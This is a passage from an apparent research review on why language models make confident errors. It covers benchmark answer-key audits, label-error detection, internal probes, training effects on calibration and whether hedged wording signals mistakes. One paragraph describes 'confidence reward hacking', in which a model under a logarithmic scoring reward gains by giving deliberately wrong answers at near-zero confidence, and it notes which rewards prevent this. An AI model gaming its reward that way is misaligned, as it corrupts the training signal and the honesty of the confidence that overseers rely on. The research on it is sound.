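| Accuracy after the audit | 90.9% | 91.9% |

Correcting the marking removed about a third of each model's apparent errors. One correction is debatable. The answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but Meyer and colleagues accepted a model's answer of eight. Connors won eight in singles and two in doubles, so the key's total may include both.

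Meyer and colleagues report that the corrections substantially improved apparent calibration, but they publish only the scores after the audit, so the size of the effect has to be estimated. A right answer with 95% stated confidence adds 0.0025 to the Brier sum, while the same answer marked wrong adds 0.9025. If all the corrected and dropped answers had 95% confidence, five marking problems in a hundred answers would have doubled DeepSeek's Brier score, which would have been about 0.087 before the audit and was 0.042 after it. Sonnet's would have been about 0.085 before the audit, compared with 0.049 after it.

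The audit could also have changed whether DeepSeek looked overconfident. Its expected calibration error after the audit was 2.9%, so its average stated confidence must have been within 2.9 points of its 90.9% accuracy, or roughly between 88% and 94%. Any average in that range is higher than the uncorrected accuracy of 86%, which would make DeepSeek look overconfident.

The number of confident errors is harder to recover, because Meyer and colleagues don't give the stated confidence for each error. The Brier scores limit how many there can be, since every error made with at least 80% confidence adds at least 0.64 to the sum. At most six of DeepSeek's nine remaining errors and seven of Sonnet's eight can have been made with that much confidence. The audit removed up to five more confident errors from DeepSeek's count and up to four from Sonnet's.

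When confidence is measured by consistency, four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight count as confident after the audit. These are the unanimous errors described earlier. If the models had also been unanimous on all the corrected and dropped answers, the counts before the audit would have been nine of 14 and six of 12. Real confident errors clearly remain, but a study without the audit could have reported about twice as many for DeepSeek and three times as many for Sonnet.

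Marking by another model can be even less reliable. In the same study, DeepSeek wrote 100 claims about people's lives, and Sonnet checked them against Wikipedia without seeing DeepSeek's confidence. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted, but when Meyer and colleagues checked them by hand, only five were.

### When the experts' key is wrong

Checking a research calculation can take an expert a day, compared with a minute for a trivia answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists and converted the answers to numbers that are hard to guess. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several problems that it had solved. When the specialists rechecked their own solutions to these problems, they found subtle errors, and in every such case their corrected answer matched Astra's. Astra's final score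 was 49 out of 50.

Chandra and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so these were not confident errors in the strict sense. But the cases show that we can no longer assume the expert who wrote a question is right when a strong model disagrees. Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that didn't specify a convention, and changed the answer key to also accept answers based on the conventions the models had used.

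Humanity's Last Exam has the most troubling record of marking errors among the well-known benchmarks. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Zhai and colleagues then reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as published, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answer keys.

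| Model | Accuracy, original → revised (%) | Calibration error, original → revised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 73 → 63 |

Calibration error fell by nearly as many points as accuracy rose, as one would expect if the models' confidence stayed about the same and only the marks changed. Most of the error remains after the revision, so faulty questions explain only part of the overconfidence measured on this exam. Zhai and colleagues used frontier models to test answers and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the revised key could still be biased towards mistakes that models share.

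The newest audit is more severe. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 98 physics questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on the exam. They blamed the question or its answer key for 86 of the failures, the grader for four and the model for eight. One question asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), which can't be negative, but the key gives −√2 instead of the correct answer, 2 − √2.

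Reviewers examined 250 rejected answers across four physics benchmarks and found only 12 real model errors. In one case, from PHYBench, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal. The reviewers' judgments are also uncertain. When two reviewers looked at the same question, they disagreed 29% of the time and a third had to decide. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced them.

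Part of the exam's problem probably comes from its rule that leading models had to fail each question, since models are nearly always marked wrong on a question with a faulty key. Suppose 3% of draft questions have faulty keys and a model answers 90% of the sound ones correctly. All the faulty drafts are accepted but only a tenth of the sound ones are, so 24% of the accepted questions are faulty.

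SimpleQA also contains a disproportionate number of questions that models fail. Haas and colleagues selected even more heavily for such questions when making their cleaned version, then removed 145 of 1,218 (12%) because of ambiguity or conflicting sources. That is four times the original estimate, although their criteria were also different. Accepting a range for numerical answers, such as the longitude of Lilongwe, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by another 1.9 points without removing any questions.

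MMLU-Redux is the standard expert relabelling of MMLU. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) included 373 of its questions in its sample, and the experts had marked nine of these (2.4%) as flawed. This is a small number of questions from a test with many subjects, and the rate could be quite different in some of them.

### Using disagreement to find bad labels

If confident disagreement with the key often points to a faulty key, it can also serve as a search tool. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used it on ten common test sets of images, text and audio. Their method comes from *Confident Learning* (2019). A classifier gives a probability to every possible label for each item, without having trained on that item. The method estimates how many labels are wrong, then flags that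 many items with the lowest margin:

$$m = p(\text{given label}) - \max_{\text{other labels}} p(\text{label})$$

If the classifier gives "cat" 0.03 and "dog" 0.95 for a picture labelled "cat", the margin is −0.92 and the item goes near the top of the list. Five crowd workers then looked at each item in the check, and Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

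On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items as errors, which gives an error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten test sets. This is a minimum because nobody checked the unflagged items. The other flags were false alarms, such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine that the classifier failed to recognise. A classifier's confident disagreement with a label is therefore a good reason to check the label, but not enough reason to change it.

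Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, replaced the single classifier with 114 language models. For each question, they fit a curve for the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ agrees with the key:

$$P(\text{agree}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\bigl(a(\theta-b)\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is how steeply the curve changes with ability, and $c$ and $d$ are the levels the curve approaches for very weak and very strong models. The method fits the curve once with $d=1$ and once with $d=0$. On a hard but sound question, stronger models agree with the answer key more often, and the first fit is better. If stronger models agree with the key less often, the second fit is better and the method flags the question.

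GPT-5.4 judged the label wrong or subjective for 81% of the flagged questions and 3% of the others. It did the checking because some 20,000 questions were too many for people to check. The method also flagged six questions from GPQA, on which strong models may have agreed on a plausible wrong option. The models' answers alone aren't enough to tell whether the models or the answer key is wrong, so Land and Bikel treat the flags as a list for review.

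These methods can also miss most of the flaws. On the 373 MMLU questions, the detectors in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* found between two and four of the nine known flaws. One that found four flagged only 11 questions, which saved reviewers a lot of work.

### Why the right answers need checking too

An audit that checks only apparent errors can raise a model's measured accuracy but never lower it. Suppose a key marks 900 of 1,000 answers right and 100 wrong, and an audit of the 100 finds that 30 were right. Measured accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. But if 2% of the 900 answers marked right were wrong and matched a faulty key, the true figure is 91.2%. Those 18 hidden errors could have a proportionally larger effect on the count of confident errors. If the audit leaves 20 confident errors and 12 of the hidden ones are also confident, the true count is 32.

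Models can give the same wrong answers as a faulty answer key. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled images, larger classifiers agreed with the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and with the corrected labels less often. In Land and Bikel's data, one model trained to score other models' answers agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels on tests of preferred answers, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen those labels in training. Some of the physicists who wrote problems for Chandra and colleagues had used AI tools to solve them, so if Astra made the same error as those tools, its answer could have been marked correct.

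Ansari and colleagues did not review any of the 252 answers that the original graders had accepted across the four benchmarks. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they removed 86 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed and none of the 104 it had passed. These removals alone would raise its pass rate in that run from 51% to 90%. In a fresh test on the remaining questions, its average score was 78.7%, up from 47.3%, but some of this rise must come from removing only questions it had failed.

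Their work on two other benchmarks suggests that selection is not the whole explanation. They checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, regardless of how the model had answered. Thirty were faulty, and they repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after these changes. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, they checked 56 of the 70 in the same way and found faults in 21.

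Researchers studying confident errors should decide in advance which answers count as equivalent, then check every confident error by hand. They should also check a random sample of the answers marked right, and rescore all the models whenever they correct the answer key, including models whose answers matched the old key. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if 100 accepted answers contain no marking mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 answers with no mistakes.

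Wei and colleagues checked their SimpleQA grader by reading 100 answers it had marked correct, 100 incorrect and 100 not attempted, and they disagreed with only two of the 300 marks. This tests the grader but not the answer key. Checking the key requires someone to look up the answers again. The checker should also not know how the answer was marked or how confident the model was. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, one author checked 420 items with the automatic scores hidden and reconciled any disagreements only afterwards.

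## Whether anything inside a model separates confident errors from confident right answers

Some confident errors remain even after careful marking, and they are of two kinds. Some are fragile. A model that wrongly answers "Sean Connery" to the Bond question might change its answer, or at least its internal activity, after a small change to the prompt, while a model that has learned the right answer would not. The CHOKE errors are of this kind, because they disappear when the introduction is removed from the prompt. Other confident errors can be as stable as right answers, so no test of stability will find them. Starting a new chat, for example, corrected none of Tran's 81 stubborn errors.

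### A test of stability

*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) uses a simple linear model to show how an error can be stable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a quantity $z$ inside a language model changes at each step by the rule $z_{t+1} = 0.5\,z_t + 1$. It settles at 2 wherever it starts, and if pushed to 3, it returns through 2.5 and 2.25. If positive values of $z$ produce the answer "yes" and the right answer is "no", the model will be wrong every time, and small pushes to $z$ won't reveal the error.

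To study such errors, Okutomi put together 532 yes-or-no factual questions in 11 domains, such as medical epidemiology, sport and technical standards. GPT-4.1 mini answered them under three policies. The first forced it to answer, the cautious policy let it abstain if a question was too vague, and the self-critical policy made it check its reasoning before answering or abstaining. An error counted as confident if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.8. The last column below shows how many confident errors would remain if the model abstained at random.

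| Policy | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Confident errors, share of all questions | With random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 100% | 36.1% | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| Cautious | 42.7% | 25.6% | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| Self-critical | 57.1% | 32.6% | 6.4% | 12.0% |

Both policies did much better than random abstention, but the model answered far fewer questions correctly under them. It gave right answers to 63.9% of the questions when forced to answer, 31.8% under the cautious policy and 38.5% under the self-critical one. Nearly a third of the answers it still gave under self-critique were wrong. Much of the effect of self-critique was on stated confidence, as the share of errors that were confident fell from 58% under the forced policy to 34%.

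Across 11 domains, Okutomi found no relationship between how much the model's confidence moved between policies and how much self-critique helped (rank correlation −0.04). One might expect a positive relationship if confident errors were fragile, and 11 domains are too few to rule one out. The error rate under the forced policy predicted the benefit of self-critique much better, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

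Okutomi then looked for fragility inside three open models. At each layer, a model computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Okutomi added a small amount of random noise $\epsilon$ to the numbers that represent the prompt, and measured how far the last token's hidden state $h$ moved relative to the size of the noise:

$$S = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{noisy}} - h_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert \epsilon \rVert}$$

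The test used 80 questions that GPT-4.1 mini had answered confidently, 40 correctly and 40 wrongly, with 40 rounds of noise for each question. Fragile errors should have a higher $S$.

| Model | Confidently right | Confidently wrong | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.82 | 17.11 | 0.30 (−0.65 to 1.28) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.98 | 15.26 | 0.29 (−0.70 to 1.22) |
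| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.51 | 4.51 | 0.00 (−0.32 to 0.32) |

None of the models showed a clear difference, and varying the amount of noise or rewording the questions didn't produce one. The self-critical prompt lowered $S$ in all three models, for example from 16.97 to 10.15 in Llama. Okutomi reads this as a sign that the prompt makes a model more stable but not better calibrated. The drop may instead come from prompt length. The self-critical prompt is probably longer, and if the noise covers every token, a longer prompt receives more noise in total, which could lower $S$ on its own.

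This is only weak evidence that confident errors are stable. The questions were grouped by whether GPT-4.1 mini answered them correctly, but the models in the noise test may have got many of the "wrong" questions right and some of the "right" ones wrong, which would make any difference harder to detect. The groups are also small, and Llama's interval still includes a difference of about half a standard deviation, or an AUROC of about 0.65. One person selected all the questions, some of which language models drafted, and no independent annotators checked the answers. A few errors in the answer key could account for a good part of the confidently wrong group.

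### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Researchers can train a model to predict whether it will be right and then examine what it has learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten small open models, using multiple-choice questions on medicine, a range of academic subjects and arithmetic. Without first answering the question, each model had to predict the probability that its original version gave to the correct option. They kept whole topics out of the training data, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology, for example, might be tested on ophthalmology.

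Before training, the percentages the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04), but the trained models' predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Part of this improvement may come from a change of method, because after training their predictions came from a readout of their internal activity instead of from their words.

The more interesting result is what the trained confidence measured. Yax and colleagues compared it with accuracy and with consistency, which they computed from the probabilities $p_j$ of the $M$ options:

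$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log M}$$

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 91% and each of the others 3%. Its consistency is 0.71. The model's accuracy on the question is 0.91 if the favoured option is right and 0.03 if it is wrong. A confidence score that follows consistency is the same in both cases.

On medical and academic questions, confidence generally tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. After training on medicine, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on new medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It was highly confident on many questions where it gave the right option almost no probability. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its real accuracy on many questions was lower. In arithmetic, its confidence correlated more closely with accuracy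 (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test resembled the training data. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, and the models had trained on harder multiplications and easy additions. When the arithmetic-trained models were tested on medicine, their confidence also followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence was closer to accuracy when a question resembled the training data and closer to consistency when it didn't. The models learned to follow consistency early in training. They learned how accurate they were on individual medical and academic questions later, and that knowledge did not carry over to new topics.

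A model can assess its consistency on any question, because it only has to detect how concentrated its answer probabilities are. To predict its accuracy, it must have learned how well it does on similar questions, which an outside observer could learn just as well. The readout was at the model's last layer, so it might simply have copied the answer probabilities. Moving it to the middle of the network lowered the correlation with accuracy to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency.

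Another possible explanation for the arithmetic result is that training on about 100,000 arithmetic questions taught the models some arithmetic as well as how accurate they are, because the training target gives some information about which option is right. The failure on new topics is also easy to overstate. On the medical and academic tests, the correlation with consistency was on average only 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy. The gap is small because a fairly competent model is usually right when it is consistent, and confident errors are the exceptions.

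### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and confidence

Developers rarely train models to predict their accuracy, but ordinary training also affects confidence. Besides arguing that reinforcement learning inflates confidence, Xie and colleagues recommend supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, as a way to restore calibration. A small example shows the difference. Suppose the right label is "yes" for 70% of the questions that look alike to a model, and it says "yes" with probability $q$. Supervised training minimises

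$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. Reinforcement learning with one point for each right label maximises $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. The model earns the most by always saying "yes", and its probability no longer reflects the 30% of cases where that is wrong.

To test this, they trained Qwen3-4B further on the same data from seven benchmarks in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They measured confidence by token probability for the classification tasks and by the yes-or-no check for the others.

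| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning was clearly best. Calibration also improved slightly under reinforcement learning and DPO, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the paper's abstract says that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the better calibration to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and inflated confidence. The sizes of the changes fit this explanation for reinforcement learning, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, but less well for DPO, where accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6.

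Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the results are better evidence that supervised training can repair confidence than that reinforcement learning damages it. In one test, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because few of its answers had a confidence between those values. The fine-tuned model's rate rose from 2% to 84%. However, the training data covered the same seven benchmarks as the tests, and Yax and colleagues' results suggest that some of the improvement might not carry over to other subjects.

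Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, provide a better test of reinforcement learning because they started with Qwen2.5-7B before any such training. They also changed the reward so that it includes a proper scoring rule. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and it receives

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usual point for being right minus the Brier penalty. The best confidence is still the answer's true chance $p$ of being right, which gives an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by giving its most likely answer and an honest confidence.

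The model's training questions came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. Some of the relevant passages were removed so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
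| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the usual reward, the model's calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46 were what it would get by always stating 100% confidence, and its AUROC was at chance. The Brier penalty corrected most of this with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, the model ranked its answers about as well as on HotpotQA, but its calibration was much worse. A model that relied on consistency could produce this pattern, since consistency carries over to new subjects, but Damani and colleagues did not test whether their model relied on it.

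The choice of scoring rule matters more in training than in evaluation, because a model in training can change its answers to get a better score. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero gets about 0, so it has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* and report that it can occur on practical datasets. They also prove which rewards prevent it. The Brier penalty prevents it as long as it has no more weight than the point for a right answer. With twice the weight of that point, deliberate errors would have a higher expected reward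 whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

### Signs of an error in the model's activity

Some recent experiments suggest that models hold more information about their errors than their consistency or stated confidence reveals. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and state its confidence. They then showed the model its answer, asked whether it was correct, and let it answer again. They trained a probe on the model's activity at the line break right after the first answer, before the model had read the request to check it.

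Among wrong answers, the probe's AUROC for predicting which ones the model would reject was 0.96, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.48 for token probability. The activity the probe reads also seems to influence the model's judgment. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the information about the answer, the model could hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring only the activity at the line break brought back about three quarters of this ability.

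The AUROC of 0.96 measures how well the probe predicts the model's own verdict, not whether the answer is true. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 answers with about 245 errors, it would reject 78 of the errors and 15 right answers. The other 167 errors would make up 18% of the answers it accepted. Gemma's stated confidence was substantially higher for the errors it accepted than for the ones it rejected, so its check mostly misses the confident errors.

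The probe was less successful at predicting corrections. On a second attempt, Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, and about a third of the wrong answers it changed became right. The probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of only 0.61, though stated confidence was close to chance at 0.52. In a repeat with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.77.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that errors caused by familiar associations are hard to detect from a model's activity because the same associations also produce right answers. For example, the link between Barack Obama and Chicago can produce a wrong answer about where he was born and a right one about where he worked as a community organiser. To find such errors, they stopped Llama-3-8B from using the subject's name when it produced the answer and measured how much its output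 probabilities changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for right answers.

Detection methods separated association-driven errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Training the model to refuse taught it to refuse 82% of the other errors but only 33% of the association-driven ones. Association-driven errors resemble right answers partly because they were selected for depending on the subject's name as heavily as right answers do. Cheang and colleagues reply that disturbing parts of the model that played no role in the selection also affected the two groups in similar ways. Association-driven errors made up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and 1% of answers about those with the fewest, so they may be common in everyday use.

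The fairest way to test whether confident errors look different inside a model is to compare right and wrong answers that are equally consistent. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) made this comparison using questions that require a calculation from a company's financial filings. Three models answered each question and then produced eight more answers. Wang kept the cases where all eight agreed with the first and trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table compares the probe's AUROC with the best result from token probability or P(True).

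| Model | Unanimous errors, share of all answers | Token probability or P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14% | 0.62 | 0.76 |

So the models' activity contains some information that separates confident errors from confident right answers. If reviewers could check a fifth of all Qwen's answers, they would catch 40% of the unanimous errors by using the probe to choose which to check, and 23% by using P(True), barely more than the 20% expected from random checks.

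It is less clear whether the probe detects the error itself. The same kind of probe reached 0.63 in a pilot test on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, so part of the result must come from surface features of the text. Most of the advantage was also present before the model had written anything, when a probe could only detect the kind of question the model often gets wrong. A probe trained on one set of financial questions scored 0.07 to 0.16 lower in AUROC on another set. These results resemble those of Yax and colleagues, whose models acquired knowledge of familiar questions.

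Tan and colleagues, who showed that semantic entropy can't detect self-consistent errors, had more success moving probes between subjects. They trained probes for four models on trivia or science questions and tested each probe on both. The ranges cover all four models.

| Probe | Errors that varied between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Other subject | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
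| Other subject, with a second model's activity | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Self-consistent errors were harder to detect in every case, but the probes stayed well above chance on a new subject. The last row adds a probe on a second model as it processes the first model's answer. This helped even when the second model was smaller. On science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879.

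## Whether the wording of an answer shows that it is wrong

Most chatbot users see only the text of an answer, usually from a single attempt, and can't examine the model's internal activity or token probabilities. Model A in the Bond example was clearly unsure, but each of its answers could still be a plain sentence such as "David Niven was the first actor to play James Bond on screen", which a user would find as convincing as Model B's "Sean Connery". An unhedged error therefore doesn't always mean that the model was confident.

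Earlier findings suggest that the wording of an answer is unlikely to show users whether it is wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes these findings, reporting that models tend to be helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty, so they hedge little. If models hedged their wrong answers with phrases such as "I think" and stated their right ones plainly, users could protect themselves without any numbers.

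### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models with roughly 27 to 120 billion parameters. They registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers. They asked each question both in full and without its referent, the person or thing it is about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

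Nobody asked the models how sure they were. Two of the researchers instead sorted the wording of each answer into three levels:

- Hedged, with phrases such as "I think" or "might".
- Qualified, with words such as "likely" or "generally". Plain statements also went here by default.
- Assertive, with words such as "definitely".

The published percentages imply these counts for the two forms of the questions together:

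| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 128 | 390 |
| Right | 72 | 579 |

Most of the wrong answers (75.3%) had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, so a hedge is some reason for doubt. But only 17% of answers had one, and the three levels of hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. A user who ignored every hedged answer would have lowered the error rate from 44.3% to 40.2% but lost 72 right answers.

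Hedging was even less useful in *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on MRI physics and scanner operation. Across 5,460 free-text answers from four models, hedging predicted errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50.

### Questions with a missing detail

The best reply to "Of which tribe was this chief?" is usually to ask which chief the user means. Each of the five models did this, or declined to answer, on about a third of the shortened questions.

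| | Full question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Error rate when the model answered | 39.1% | 52.0% |

When the referent was removed, the models gave slightly fewer wrong answers but far fewer right ones, so the error rate among answers rose by 13 percentage points. The error rates with and without the referent cover different sets of questions. In the 469 cases where a model answered both forms of a question, removing the referent turned 97 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, lowering accuracy by 16 points.

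The answer key can mark an answer wrong even when it is correct for the model's reading of the question. For example, a model that took "this chief" to be Sitting Bull and answered "Lakota" would be right about Sitting Bull but still marked wrong. The model could avoid misleading anyone by naming the chief it had in mind. Yet Sadi and colleagues, using a keyword search, found that only 27 of 471 answers to the shortened questions (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

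The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the shortened questions, compared with 22.3% for the full questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sadi and colleagues conclude that the wording of a guess doesn't reveal that it is one. That is a little too strong, since hedging on right answers doubled, from 8.2% for full questions to 16.4% for shortened ones. Overall, the models hedged about 14% of their answers to full questions and 22% of their answers to shortened ones, so they did respond to the missing detail. But the extra hedges did little to help users identify wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 28 percentage points more often than unhedged ones on full questions, and only 16 points more often on shortened ones.

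### How well the results hold up

The 75.3% figure depends on how the researchers coded the answers. "It was likely the Apache" and "It was the Apache" both count as unhedged, and only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive. Most of the models' errors were in plain sentences, which readers probably take as confident, but the researchers did not test this. The two raters agreed only moderately about wording at first. After they reread the definitions and rescored the wording, they agreed on all 359 answers they had both coded, which suggests that they were applying something close to a list of words. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging.

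Fourteen questions, all from MMLU, referred to answer options that the models never saw ("Which of the following..."). The models answered 92% of these incorrectly even in full form. Excluding them lowers the error rate to 34.1% for full questions and 48.8% for shortened ones, and slightly increases the effect of the missing referent.

More seriously, both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although their own rules classed them as abstentions. Their high agreement hid the mistake because both had made it. Sadi and colleagues reviewed 468 replies with the help of an AI model and changed 247 labels to abstentions, 238 of them on shortened questions. An earlier version of the study had reported figures based on the old labels.

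This change accounts for almost the entire clarification rate, because only one other reply to a shortened question counted as an abstention. If all 238 replies had stayed as errors, the error rate on shortened questions would have been 68% instead of 52%. Many of these replies contain phrases such as "I'm not sure", so counting them as errors would probably have made hedging look like a better warning of error than it is.

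The new labels follow the original rules and make the effect of missing information smaller, and anyone can check them against the old ones in the published data. This reduces the suspicion that changing labels after scoring would normally raise. The rise in the error rate and the finding that hedging is a weak signal for these models both seem solid. The clarification rate is less certain as a general figure, because it depends on how much information each shortened question lost.

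Sadi and colleagues found a higher error rate on specialist questions than on general ones (57.4% against 34.0%). But more than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to provoke common misconceptions, so the difference may have little to do with specialist knowledge. They also dropped a planned test of consistency, and the service they used returned no token probabilities, so we can't tell how many of the 390 unhedged errors were confident by any measure other than wording.

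### An audit of Apple's on-device model

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) looked for visible signs of error other than hedges in a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on Apple devices and is available to outside app developers. On questions from TriviaQA and a multilingual version of MMLU, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47). About 68% of its answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

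They then compared 15 visible features, including length, readability, hedging, specific detail and stated confidence, in 3,019 short answers with at least that much confidence, 858 right and 2,161 wrong. The most informative feature would have an AUROC of only about 0.53 on its own. A classifier that used all the features reached 0.55, and a more flexible one reached 0.57.

Pandey and colleagues call this result statistically indistinguishable from chance, but the 95% interval for the first classifier runs from 0.525 to 0.571, which excludes 0.5. Their test shows instead that the AUROC is below 0.60, which they chose as the lowest value of any practical use. They also state that the Apple model's errors are harder to spot than those of three similar models, but one of the three, Gemma-3-4B, had a slightly lower AUROC (0.542 against 0.548). They counted an answer as right only if it exactly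 matched the answer key after the text was tidied up. This may have marked some right answers wrong, which would make the right and wrong groups look more alike than they are.

Repeated sampling identified wrong answers much better than any signal found in a single answer. The table compares AUROCs on TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Signal | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
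| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging relative to checking in the model's reasoning | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Pandey and colleagues turned this into a filter that withholds an answer when the five samples disagree too much. On 103 factual questions, their percentages imply that it cut the wrong answers from 59 to 5 and the right ones from 44 to 24. Accuracy among the answers it kept rose from 43% to 83%, but it answered only 28% of the questions. In the five remaining errors, the model had repeated a wrong answer, as Model B does. Generating five answers also takes more time and battery power, so an app might reserve the filter for questions where an error would be serious.

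The filter did even better on questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist. Without it, the Apple model gave confident answers to 69% of 110 such questions. In a test on 76 of them, the filter reduced confident answers from 57 to 2. The model seems to make up a different answer each time, which looks suspicious when five answers are compared but can't be seen from one.

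### What people notice

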